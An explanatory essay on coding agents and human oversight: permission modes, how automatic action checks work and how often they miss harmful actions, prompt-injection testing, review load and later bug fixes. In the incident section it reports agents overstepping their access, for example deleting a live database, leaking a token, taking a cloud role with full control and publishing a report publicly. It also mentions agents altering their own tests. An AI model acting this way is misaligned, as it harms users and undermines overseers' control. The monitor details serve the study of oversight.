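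Agents have become much better at building whole programs, but with an average score of 79.5%, about one test in five still fails. Users may find such a program helpful as a first draft but unacceptable as a replacement for the original. More computation helps only up to a point. Lyu and colleagues' extended runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and subagents cost an average of about $500 each, compared with less than $20 for an ordinary run, and one of the programs still had a serious fault.

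A new project is usually easier than an old one of the same size. In a new project, the agent can choose the structure, and no other code depends on it yet. An old codebase has conventions that nobody wrote down and code that other programs rely on in unexpected ways. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, for example, the hard part was satisfying the people who would have to maintain the code.

The trials of programmers' speed are consistent with this, although they differ in many other ways. In Peng and colleagues' trial, freelancers wrote a small server from a template much faster with Copilot. METR's developers had more advanced tools but worked on established projects, and AI slowed them down.

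New projects soon develop the problems of older ones, particularly when agents write code quickly. Carlini's compiler was two weeks old when new features began to break existing ones.

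## Human approval and monitoring while the agent works

Larger tasks usually take more tool calls, so a human who wants to approve each call must keep returning to the screen. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Coding agents therefore have settings that control how often the harness requests approval.

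### Permission settings

When an agent requests an action that might do harm, the harness can ask the human, look for the action on a list the human has already approved, have a second model judge it, or run it without a check. Claude Code, Copilot and Codex offer all four options. The table gives each product's names for them, according to Anthropic, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

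| What the harness does | Claude Code | Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the human | Manual | Manual permissions | Default Permissions |
| Runs actions on a list | Allow rules | Approved commands, sites and files | Command rules |
| Has a model check the action | Auto | Assisted permissions | Auto-Review |
| Runs the action without asking | Bypass permissions | Allow all | Full Access |

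Products differ in how many actions need the user's approval. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it edits the project's files and runs commands without asking. It needs approval to use the internet or change files elsewhere. When repairing `parse_price`, Claude Code in manual mode would ask before changing `prices.js` and again before running the tests, while Codex would do both without asking.

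Claude Code also has a mode that accepts file edits automatically but still requires approval for most shell commands. In its plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the human approves the plan.

A list of approved actions removes the prompts for routine work. If the shop's programmer adds `npm test` to the list, the agent can run the tests without asking but still has to ask before running other commands. Copilot offers to remember an approval for the current session or permanently. A deny rule in Claude Code blocks an action in every mode, even when the user has turned off the prompts, while the closest equivalent in Copilot's command list only brings the prompt back. Microsoft warns that Copilot's list is a convenience and not a security boundary.

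Turning off the prompts is the riskiest option, and Microsoft advises users to do so only in projects they trust. Copilot's Autopilot mode also answers the agent's own questions, so the work never waits for a human. For companies that don't want employees to have this choice, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators stop Copilot from skipping the prompts. OpenAI requires Codex to run in a sandbox on its staff's computers, uses the automatic reviewer, and limits which internet addresses Codex can reach.

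### Four forms of oversight

Approving actions is only one way developers keep an agent under control. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who had experience with coding agents. It identifies four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result.

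Some developers put a lot of work into setting limits for the agent. One kept a list of things it must never delete, and another constantly improved the project's instruction file. Others used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, perhaps because they relied mostly on prompts and seldom wrote lasting instructions.

Developers planned with the agent to prevent mistakes that would be harder to find later. They discussed the design before coding began, divided the task into parts they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves. They often found it hard to judge how much detail to give the agent. The shop's programmer, for example, might not think to mention that an empty price should cause an error, because a colleague would already know that.

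Most of the developers never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning during a run, and the others mainly glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting the agent partway through often didn't work, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

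Developers talked most about reviewing the finished work, which they did more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

Faced with more code than they could comfortably read, the developers took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
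- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries, or the names of the functions it had written, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The shortcuts save time, but unless a person wrote the tests, they all depend on the agent's own account or judgment. If an agent plans to remove the commas from prices and then removes only the first one, its plan and summary will both look right. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing two agents is a better check, although both can make the same mistake.

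The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed in July and August 2025 worked at Microsoft. The study can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Live monitoring may have become more important since then, because agents now work for longer.

### How long agents work and how often users interrupt them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger group, the users of Claude Code. It measured the length of turns. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then shortened somewhat.

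Experienced users approved fewer actions individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic concludes that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that regulators should not require humans to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it would also benefit commercially if regulators took this advice.

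The figures fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the records show what users clicked, not whether they were watching. Users who turn off the prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing an action, so they must interrupt it to make the same correction. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, they had to average about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

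Users' reasons for interrupting suggest they were mostly steering the work. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% they had enough help to continue alone. So the higher rate of interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users would stop a dangerous command, particularly one that takes less than a second to run.

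Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. This kind of oversight doesn't require anyone to watch the agent, but it works only if the model detects that it needs help.

### Do people read the prompts?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

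Most actions are harmless, so even a very careful person would approve nearly all of them. The 97% is therefore weak evidence for Anthropic's view that many users approve prompts by reflex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests in one test. The comparison with plans is also less informative than it looks, because a programmer may reject a safe plan when another design would be better, whereas there is little to disagree with in a request to run the tests.

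Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

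Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop would make sense if people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed, so adding this kind of human approval to the check would have added almost no safety.

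The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and mistakes had no consequences for them. A programmer who sees a command that would wipe the shop's real customer database might react differently. The study is better evidence that attention fades than that developers in general miss 86% of dangerous commands.

A survey of developers who use agents in their own work offers some support. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among less careful reviewers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

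Being careful with code doesn't seem to make people much more careful with an agent's actions, and knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. But developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

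The 61% figure would include a developer who often approves web searches without close review but reads every command that deletes something, which may be a sensible way to work. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, not a random sample of developers. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about lists of approved actions, which affect how many prompts a person sees.

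Of the developers surveyed, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which live monitoring was rare, but the survey came a year later and people may overstate how closely they watch. The developers' reasons for intervening resemble those in Anthropic's records. They had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

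Although 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

### How the automatic check works

An automatic check replaces the human at the permission prompt with a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, which has four main steps:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check, since these actions can rarely do lasting damage.
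2. For most other actions, including shell commands, the harness sends the second model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision.
3. The second model makes a quick decision and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If the model still objects, the harness blocks the action and tells the agent why. The agent can then look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the human.

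In the earlier example, the check should block the agent's command to wipe the shop's customer database, because the programmer asked only for a repair. The agent might then load its test data into a separate database. If the programmer had explicitly asked to empty the customer database, the check could allow the same command, because its decision depends on what the user wanted as well as what the command does.

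Anthropic tested an early version of the check on two sets of real actions by agents at the company. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far while trying to be helpful. With so few cases in the second set, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

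The second look in step 3 greatly reduces needless blocks but makes the check somewhat less safe. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about 850 in 10,000 instead of 40, but it missed only about 7% of the overeager ones. A company that cared only about safety might have used the quick decision alone, but users who face hundreds of needless blocks may turn the check off.

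Codex uses its sandbox to reduce the number of actions that need approval. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed none. A user who approved actions by hand would have been prompted for the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found another way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

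When the second model doesn't approve an action under Copilot's Assisted permissions, Microsoft has the harness ask the human instead of sending the agent to look for an alternative. This interrupts the human more often, but it leaves the final decision in doubtful cases to a person.

### How often the check fails

The share of harmful actions that a check misses depends heavily on the test. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research try to get synthetic attacks past auto mode, and then strengthened the check. Trębacz and colleagues tested the Codex reviewer on invented cases of overeager behavior. The highest miss rate comes from a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports this figure second-hand.

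| Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, synthetic attacks after strengthening (Anthropic) | 7% |
| Codex, invented overeager actions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 10% |
| Claude Code, commands shown to paid testers (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Claude Code, 52 real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Claude Code, deliberately ambiguous tasks (besthub.dev) | 81% |

In the ambiguous tasks, auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's request and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary work, because the test concentrated on borderline cases and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a recent model. But they are consistent with Anthropic's own finding that the check is less reliable at judging permission than at recognizing danger. A programmer who uses auto mode therefore has good reason to state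 exactly what the agent may delete or change.

### Auto mode becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its plans for individuals and small teams. By November 12, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can switch back to manual mode, and companies can turn auto mode off. Runs with no human present still start in manual mode, where the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance.

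Anthropic justified the change by saying that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. For one measure, the company had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting records from a working database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

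This comparison is weaker than it looks, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or more experience. The percentages also leave out sessions the system didn't flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which cause serious harm. If the system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, serious harm appears in 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, although the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish the figures needed to rule this out.

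Another test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run it, and none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with approval prompts turned off and no automatic check. The models' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of the result, and the test shows little about what the check adds.

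Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. All the favorable results come from Anthropic or companies it hired, and Anthropic benefits when its agents can work without stopping. Anthropic says customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, although these customers may also have differed in other ways.

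Whether auto mode makes someone safer probably depends on what that person did before. For the quarter of sessions that started without prompts, almost any check is an improvement. Auto mode is probably also an improvement for people who approve everything by reflex. Anthropic wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command, and the company still recommends human review for risky changes to important systems. No published test compares the check with careful review by developers protecting their own systems.

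Anthropic says the new default, auto mode, also encourages Claude Code to keep working without stopping for clarification, though it can still ask questions when the user's request calls for them. In February, Anthropic had described such questions as an important kind of oversight. The check can block a dangerous command, but it isn't designed to detect that the agent has misunderstood what the programmer wants. Wu and colleagues found in their survey that such misunderstandings were the most common reason for intervening.

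### Damage by agents

Anthropic keeps an internal record of incidents involving its agents. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeager attempts to help, but doesn't say whether a person had approved the actions.

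The automatic check was running in three later cases, and Anthropic reports that it blocked the harmful action each time:

- An agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website.
- During a long session, an agent tried to stop processes in about 2,000 places at once and prepared deletions that would have ended other people's training runs.
- A user asked for permission to view billing information, and the agent chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account.

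These examples show the kind of mistake the check can catch, but Anthropic selected them, and they don't show how often the check fails. They also show that an agent can cause trouble without any hostile instruction. In the first, the agent was only trying to finish the task after an ordinary error.

In a more serious incident in 2025, a coding agent sold by the company Replit deleted a live database. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the case as an example of a large-scale, irreversible error, but they don't describe what oversight was in place.

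Claude Code's automatic check blocks deployments if the user has said to wait for a review, but that instruction can be lost when the harness summarizes a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

Willison prefers to limit what an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision does little harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 59% of the responses mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of the agent's actions or a way to undo mistakes. The shop's programmer could give the agent a test database and keep the password for the real one off the computer where the agent runs. If the programmer then approved the wrong command, or the automatic check missed it, the agent could delete only test data.

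## Human review of the finished code

Keeping the database password away from an agent protects the shop's customer records, but faulty code can still reach customers. Code review is people's last chance to catch it before it joins the shared code, and reviewers have much more to check than they used to. Programmers and agents merged 1.3 billion pull requests on GitHub in the year to September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier.

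### How many pull requests agents start

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the September total as 110 million, about six times the March total. GitHub mentions better models, better tools and more agents running on remote servers, but does not attribute the growth to any one of them.

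Pull requests without a detected agent seem to have grown too. The published figures imply roughly 90 million in March and as many as 165 million in September. Agents that GitHub failed to detect may have started some of them, which is why *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes the company's 40% as a minimum.

Outsiders have counted far fewer agent pull requests than GitHub has. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that agents co-wrote 10% of pull requests across a million open-source repositories in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. The tracking site Amplifying's averages for six agents between May and August add up to about 138,000 pull requests per weekday, while GitHub's September figure works out at 3.7 million per day.

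Most of this gap probably comes from private repositories, which GitHub generally includes in its totals but outsiders can't search. The dates matter too, because activity picked up around June. Outsiders also depend on the marks agents leave, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and some agents leave hardly any. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found a mark on fewer than 2% of Codex's commits in data from 2025.

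These counts don't measure how much code agents write, because a person may rewrite most of an agent's draft before merging it, and a pull request may change a few lines or thousands. However, agents' pull requests are more likely than others to change more than one file (about 87% compared with 79%, according to Rojas).

### Have reviewers become less careful?

People might start approving changes too easily when they have so much more to review. Awan (2026) tested this in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, which follows 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents became active there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories with no active agents.

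The study subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with agents. If the average review time fell from 10 hours to 7 in both groups, the estimated effect of agents would be (7 − 10) − (7 − 10), or zero. After this subtraction, the only large effect was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing also improved slightly.

Longer descriptions may not mean that developers took more care, since an agent can write them. The comparison group may also have used chat assistants, or agents that left no mark, and subtracting that group's results would hide any effect these tools had on reviewing. So the study is good evidence that the arrival of agents in a repository did not by itself make reviewers careless. But it also found that reviews had become less thorough overall, and it can't rule out that AI contributed to that.

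Reviewers don't seem to trust code from agents more than code from people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most had less initial trust in a pull request if AI wrote it. They paid more attention to its size and to the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent. But they reported checking AI-written and human-written changes in much the same ways. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. The extra rounds could be due to more careful reviewing or to worse code.

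### Missing reviews and missing records

Other data seem to suggest that people barely review agents' work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests received no review on GitHub. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues put the share with no recorded human review at 61.4%.

Someone may have reviewed an agent's code even if GitHub has no record of a review. A programmer may read every line of the diff in an editor, run the tests, then open the pull request and merge it a minute later without writing a comment. This is probably common in small projects, where the programmer who started the agent may be the only person available to review its work.

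Records can also overstate how much people checked. A colleague can approve a change without opening the file. Duma and colleagues found that people who comment on an agent's pull request are often steering the agent rather than judging the code. Someone who writes "Fix the failing test", for example, may not have read the diff. They therefore warn against treating review activity as a measure of human oversight.

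The 61.4% also includes pull requests that nobody merged, so it is not the share of agents' code that entered projects unread. Nobody can calculate that share from GitHub's records, because they don't show whether anyone read the code.

Comparing agents' pull requests with people's is more informative, since many of the same gaps affect both. Within the same repositories, human-written pull requests were more likely than agents' to receive direct feedback from people and to have only human reviewers. Agents' changes therefore probably get less independent human attention. Part of the difference may be that the person who prompted the agent has already reviewed its change, whereas only the author has seen a colleague's change.

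### Bugs found after merging

If reviewers miss more mistakes in agents' code than in people's, more of the agents' code should need fixing later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later fixes to the code from 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents and 5,044 by people, all in popular open-source repositories.

The researchers first searched for bug repairs that were merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. Two people sorted a sample of these possible fixes into real fixes and coincidences, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the rest. When one of the researchers checked a sample of the model's decisions, 90% of the fixes it had confirmed were real. The table covers the period for which the researchers had both kinds of pull request.

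| Author of the merged change (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | Pull requests | Possible fix within 30 days | Confirmed fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2,012 | 20.9% | 3.68% |
| Human | 4,063 | 14.7% | 2.34% |

The researchers express the difference as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the share of changes that needed a fix divided by the share that didn't. The odds are 3.68 / 96.32, or 0.038, for agents and 2.34 / 97.66, or 0.024, for people. Because some repositories have more bugs than others, the researchers also compared agents and people within each of the 218 repositories where both had merged changes. In that comparison, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

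The difference is small in absolute terms, about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes. The true number of bugs is higher for both groups, because the method misses repairs that took longer than 30 days or changed other files, and bugs that nobody noticed.

When an agent's change needed a fix, the same agent opened the fix 69.6% of the time, and a person did 27.4% of the time. The same-agent share ranged from 59% for Codex to 95% for Copilot. These figures show who submitted the repair, not who found the bug. If a customer of the shop complains about a wrong price and the programmer tells Codex to fix it, the repair counts as Codex's. Programmers who use one agent for most of their work will naturally use it for repairs too.

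All the changes in the comparison date from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier, and most of the agents' changes came from Codex and Devin. Both products now run on much stronger models. The ratio of 1.62 therefore describes what reviewers let through in 2025 better than it describes the code agents write today.

A change can also fail to do what its description promises without anyone opening a fix. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests that agents wrote to make software faster, and reran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine had no significant effect or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered. Only 11% of the performance fixes in the full study came with a performance test or benchmark, so reviewers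 usually had to trust the claim or measure the speed themselves.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, although their changes to agents' code were more often corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which code written with AI was no harder for other developers to extend later. Agents' merged code seems to need repair somewhat more often than people's, but these results don't suggest that it is generally unmaintainable.

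### More code without more finished work

Reviewers who catch more problems before merging protect quality but slow the work down. Chen and Stratton studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), using records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered about 300 million events such as commits, meetings and completed tasks.

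Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at companies that had adopted a tool with changes at those that hadn't yet. This works if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the tool. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long legal and security approval took, which has little to do with how fast a company was growing.

| Change after adoption (Chen and Stratton) | Autocomplete and chat assistants | Agents |
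|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks | small, not significant | small, not significant |

Companies record their tasks as "issues" in a program called Jira and usually close an issue once the code is in use. Agents did not significantly increase the number of closed issues, or of completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. The estimates do not rule out a gain of up to 12%, but that is still much less than the 30% increase in code. To check whether issues had become larger, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each one would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

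Reviews took longer after companies adopted agents. A larger share of pull requests needed revisions, and reviewers wrote more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. This could be because reviewers have too little time for the additional pull requests, or because the drafts are worse and need more work.

A small example shows how the two can combine. Suppose a team can do 100 reviews a week and receives 64 pull requests. If a quarter of them need changes and come back once, the team does 80 reviews. With 23% more pull requests it needs to do about 98. That is still possible, but waiting times rise sharply as a team approaches its limit. In a basic model of a queue, the average time to finish a review is proportional to

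1 / (capacity − demand)

so it becomes (100 − 80) / (100 − 98.4), or 12.5, times as long. If half the pull requests now come back instead of a quarter, the team needs to do 118 reviews a week and falls further behind every week.

Lack of time explains the delays well, but not why reviewers ask for more changes, since overloaded reviewers would more likely ask for fewer. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reports that requests for changes nearly doubled while the average pull request stayed the same size, which suggests that the drafts were worse.

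Reviewers may also have become stricter. People who distrust AI-written code may ask for more changes to a draft of the same quality, and according to the article, some companies tightened their approval rules after outages. Reviewer capacity was clearly a problem in at least one case in the article, where a junior engineer could produce commits quickly but the only person allowed to approve them looked at the work about once a week.

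Both explanations are probably partly right, since every poor draft also uses up review time. Hiring reviewers helps if review time is short, but if poor drafts are the main problem, a company may gain more by having agents test their work properly before opening a pull request. The many rejections in METR's maintainer study also suggest that drafts often need work. Chen and Stratton's data end before the jump in agents' pull requests that GitHub recorded in the summer of 2026. Reviewers now receive many more drafts, though newer models may write better ones.

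Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar conclusion from different data. They find that large gains in coding only partly carry over to released software, because people still do other steps in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula that economists use, if both kinds of effort count equally, output is

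Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, each starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by only 21%, and no amount of additional AI effort can raise it by more than 26% unless people do more too. The equal weights are an assumption for the sake of the example, but the pattern is the same with others. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

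### Agents as reviewers

If people are too slow, companies can have agents do some of the reviewing. Duma and colleagues found that agents already dominated the reviews of AI-generated pull requests. The shop's harness could start a second agent when the first one opens its pull request. The second agent would receive the diff and the bug description, read the surrounding code, and perhaps run `parse_price` on a few prices of its own. If it tried a price above a million on the version that removes only the first comma, it could post a comment explaining the mistake. The first agent could then correct the line before a person saw it.

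*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether. Part of its evidence is the rapid rise in SWE-bench scores. This evidence is indirect because each task describes the bug, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has mentioned.

A second agent's review helps less if that agent makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 10% of the first agent's changes contain a serious bug and the reviewing agent catches 70% of those bugs. Then 3% of the changes would reach the shared code with a serious bug. But if half of the bugs come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the reviewer would miss all of those and catch 70% of the rest, so 6.5% of the changes (5% + 0.3 × 5%) would reach the shared code with a serious bug.

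A reviewing agent that starts with an empty context window at least doesn't inherit the first agent's reasoning. Using a model from another company may further reduce the overlap between the two agents. Neither measure helps if the programmer left something important out of the task description, such as the German prices, because both agents rely on that description.

Agents can also respond to reviewers' comments for the author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a report that developers at Google used edits generated by machine learning to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. When one agent writes the code and responds to a second agent's comments, the pull request may look thoroughly reviewed even though no person has taken part. People can still help by deciding whether the change was a good idea, which doesn't require reading every line.

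### A healthcare platform without line-by-line review

Some people no longer try to read all the code their agents write. Reading it is slow and unpopular, and 59% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written was very or extremely demanding. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 300 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take 50 hours.

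The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had no formal training in software and couldn't have relied on reading the code anyway. The platform handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records. By then, a typical change went through these steps:

1. The agent read the project's rulebook and its lists of unfinished work, since each session started with an empty context window.
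2. The operator described a feature, and approved or revised the agent's plan.
3. The agent wrote the code, and the harness ran the project's tests.
4. A separate agent, with no access to the first one's conversation, reviewed the change.
5. The operator tried the feature in a private copy of the platform.
6. The operator decided whether to release it.

The operator also had new agents audit the whole system for problems that the usual steps had missed. For hard decisions, models from several companies answered the same question separately, and the operator compared their advice. When someone confirmed a bug, an agent looked for similar ones elsewhere and added tests where appropriate. The coding agents never had access to real patients' data.

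Control therefore rested on a few decisions about what to build, what to remember and what to release. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four public lists of security weaknesses and requirements that the project had not used when it created the checks. The checks already covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. An item counted as covered if a check existed for it, which doesn't prove that the check worked or that the platform was secure.

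Several checks did fail. Some confirmed that backup steps had taken place, but not that anyone could restore data from the backup. One audit stopped running without reporting an error. One report calculated its success rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so if 90 of 100 checks passed and the other 10 never ran, it would show 100%. The most damaging failure came from a monitor that treated long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

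These failures were all in places the operator couldn't see. In the shop, the programmer could check the laptop's price by visiting the page, but would have to restore a backup to find out whether it worked. Ferris and Bonilla recommend asking whether a check measures the outcome itself, whether there is proof that it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and how much damage a wrong check could do.

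Compilers offer a precedent for not reading an agent's code. Programmers once wrote processor instructions by hand, but gradually stopped reading them after compilers began to produce them. They relied instead on tests of the compilers, and later on mathematical proofs that some compilers were correct. But a compiler translates a program according to fixed rules, whereas an agent has to guess what a vague request means and may change the tests meant to check its code. Ferris and Bonilla accept that these differences limit the comparison.

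The study covers one project and has no comparison, so it can't show whether ordinary review would have left the platform with more or fewer bugs. The operator also designed much of the process and may have described it too favorably. The reviewing agents used models from the same family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. The case does show that someone who can't review code can still catch and correct many problems, and that the checks themselves need to be verified.

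People also learn how a program works by reviewing its code, and tests don't replace that. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which programmers completed an initial task better with an agent but understood the code less well. When they later had to extend it without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that when a programmer leaves a project, an experienced colleague usually takes over the abandoned code, but when an agent writes and repairs its own changes, there is no such colleague. The agents' terms of service still make the human user legally responsible for the code.
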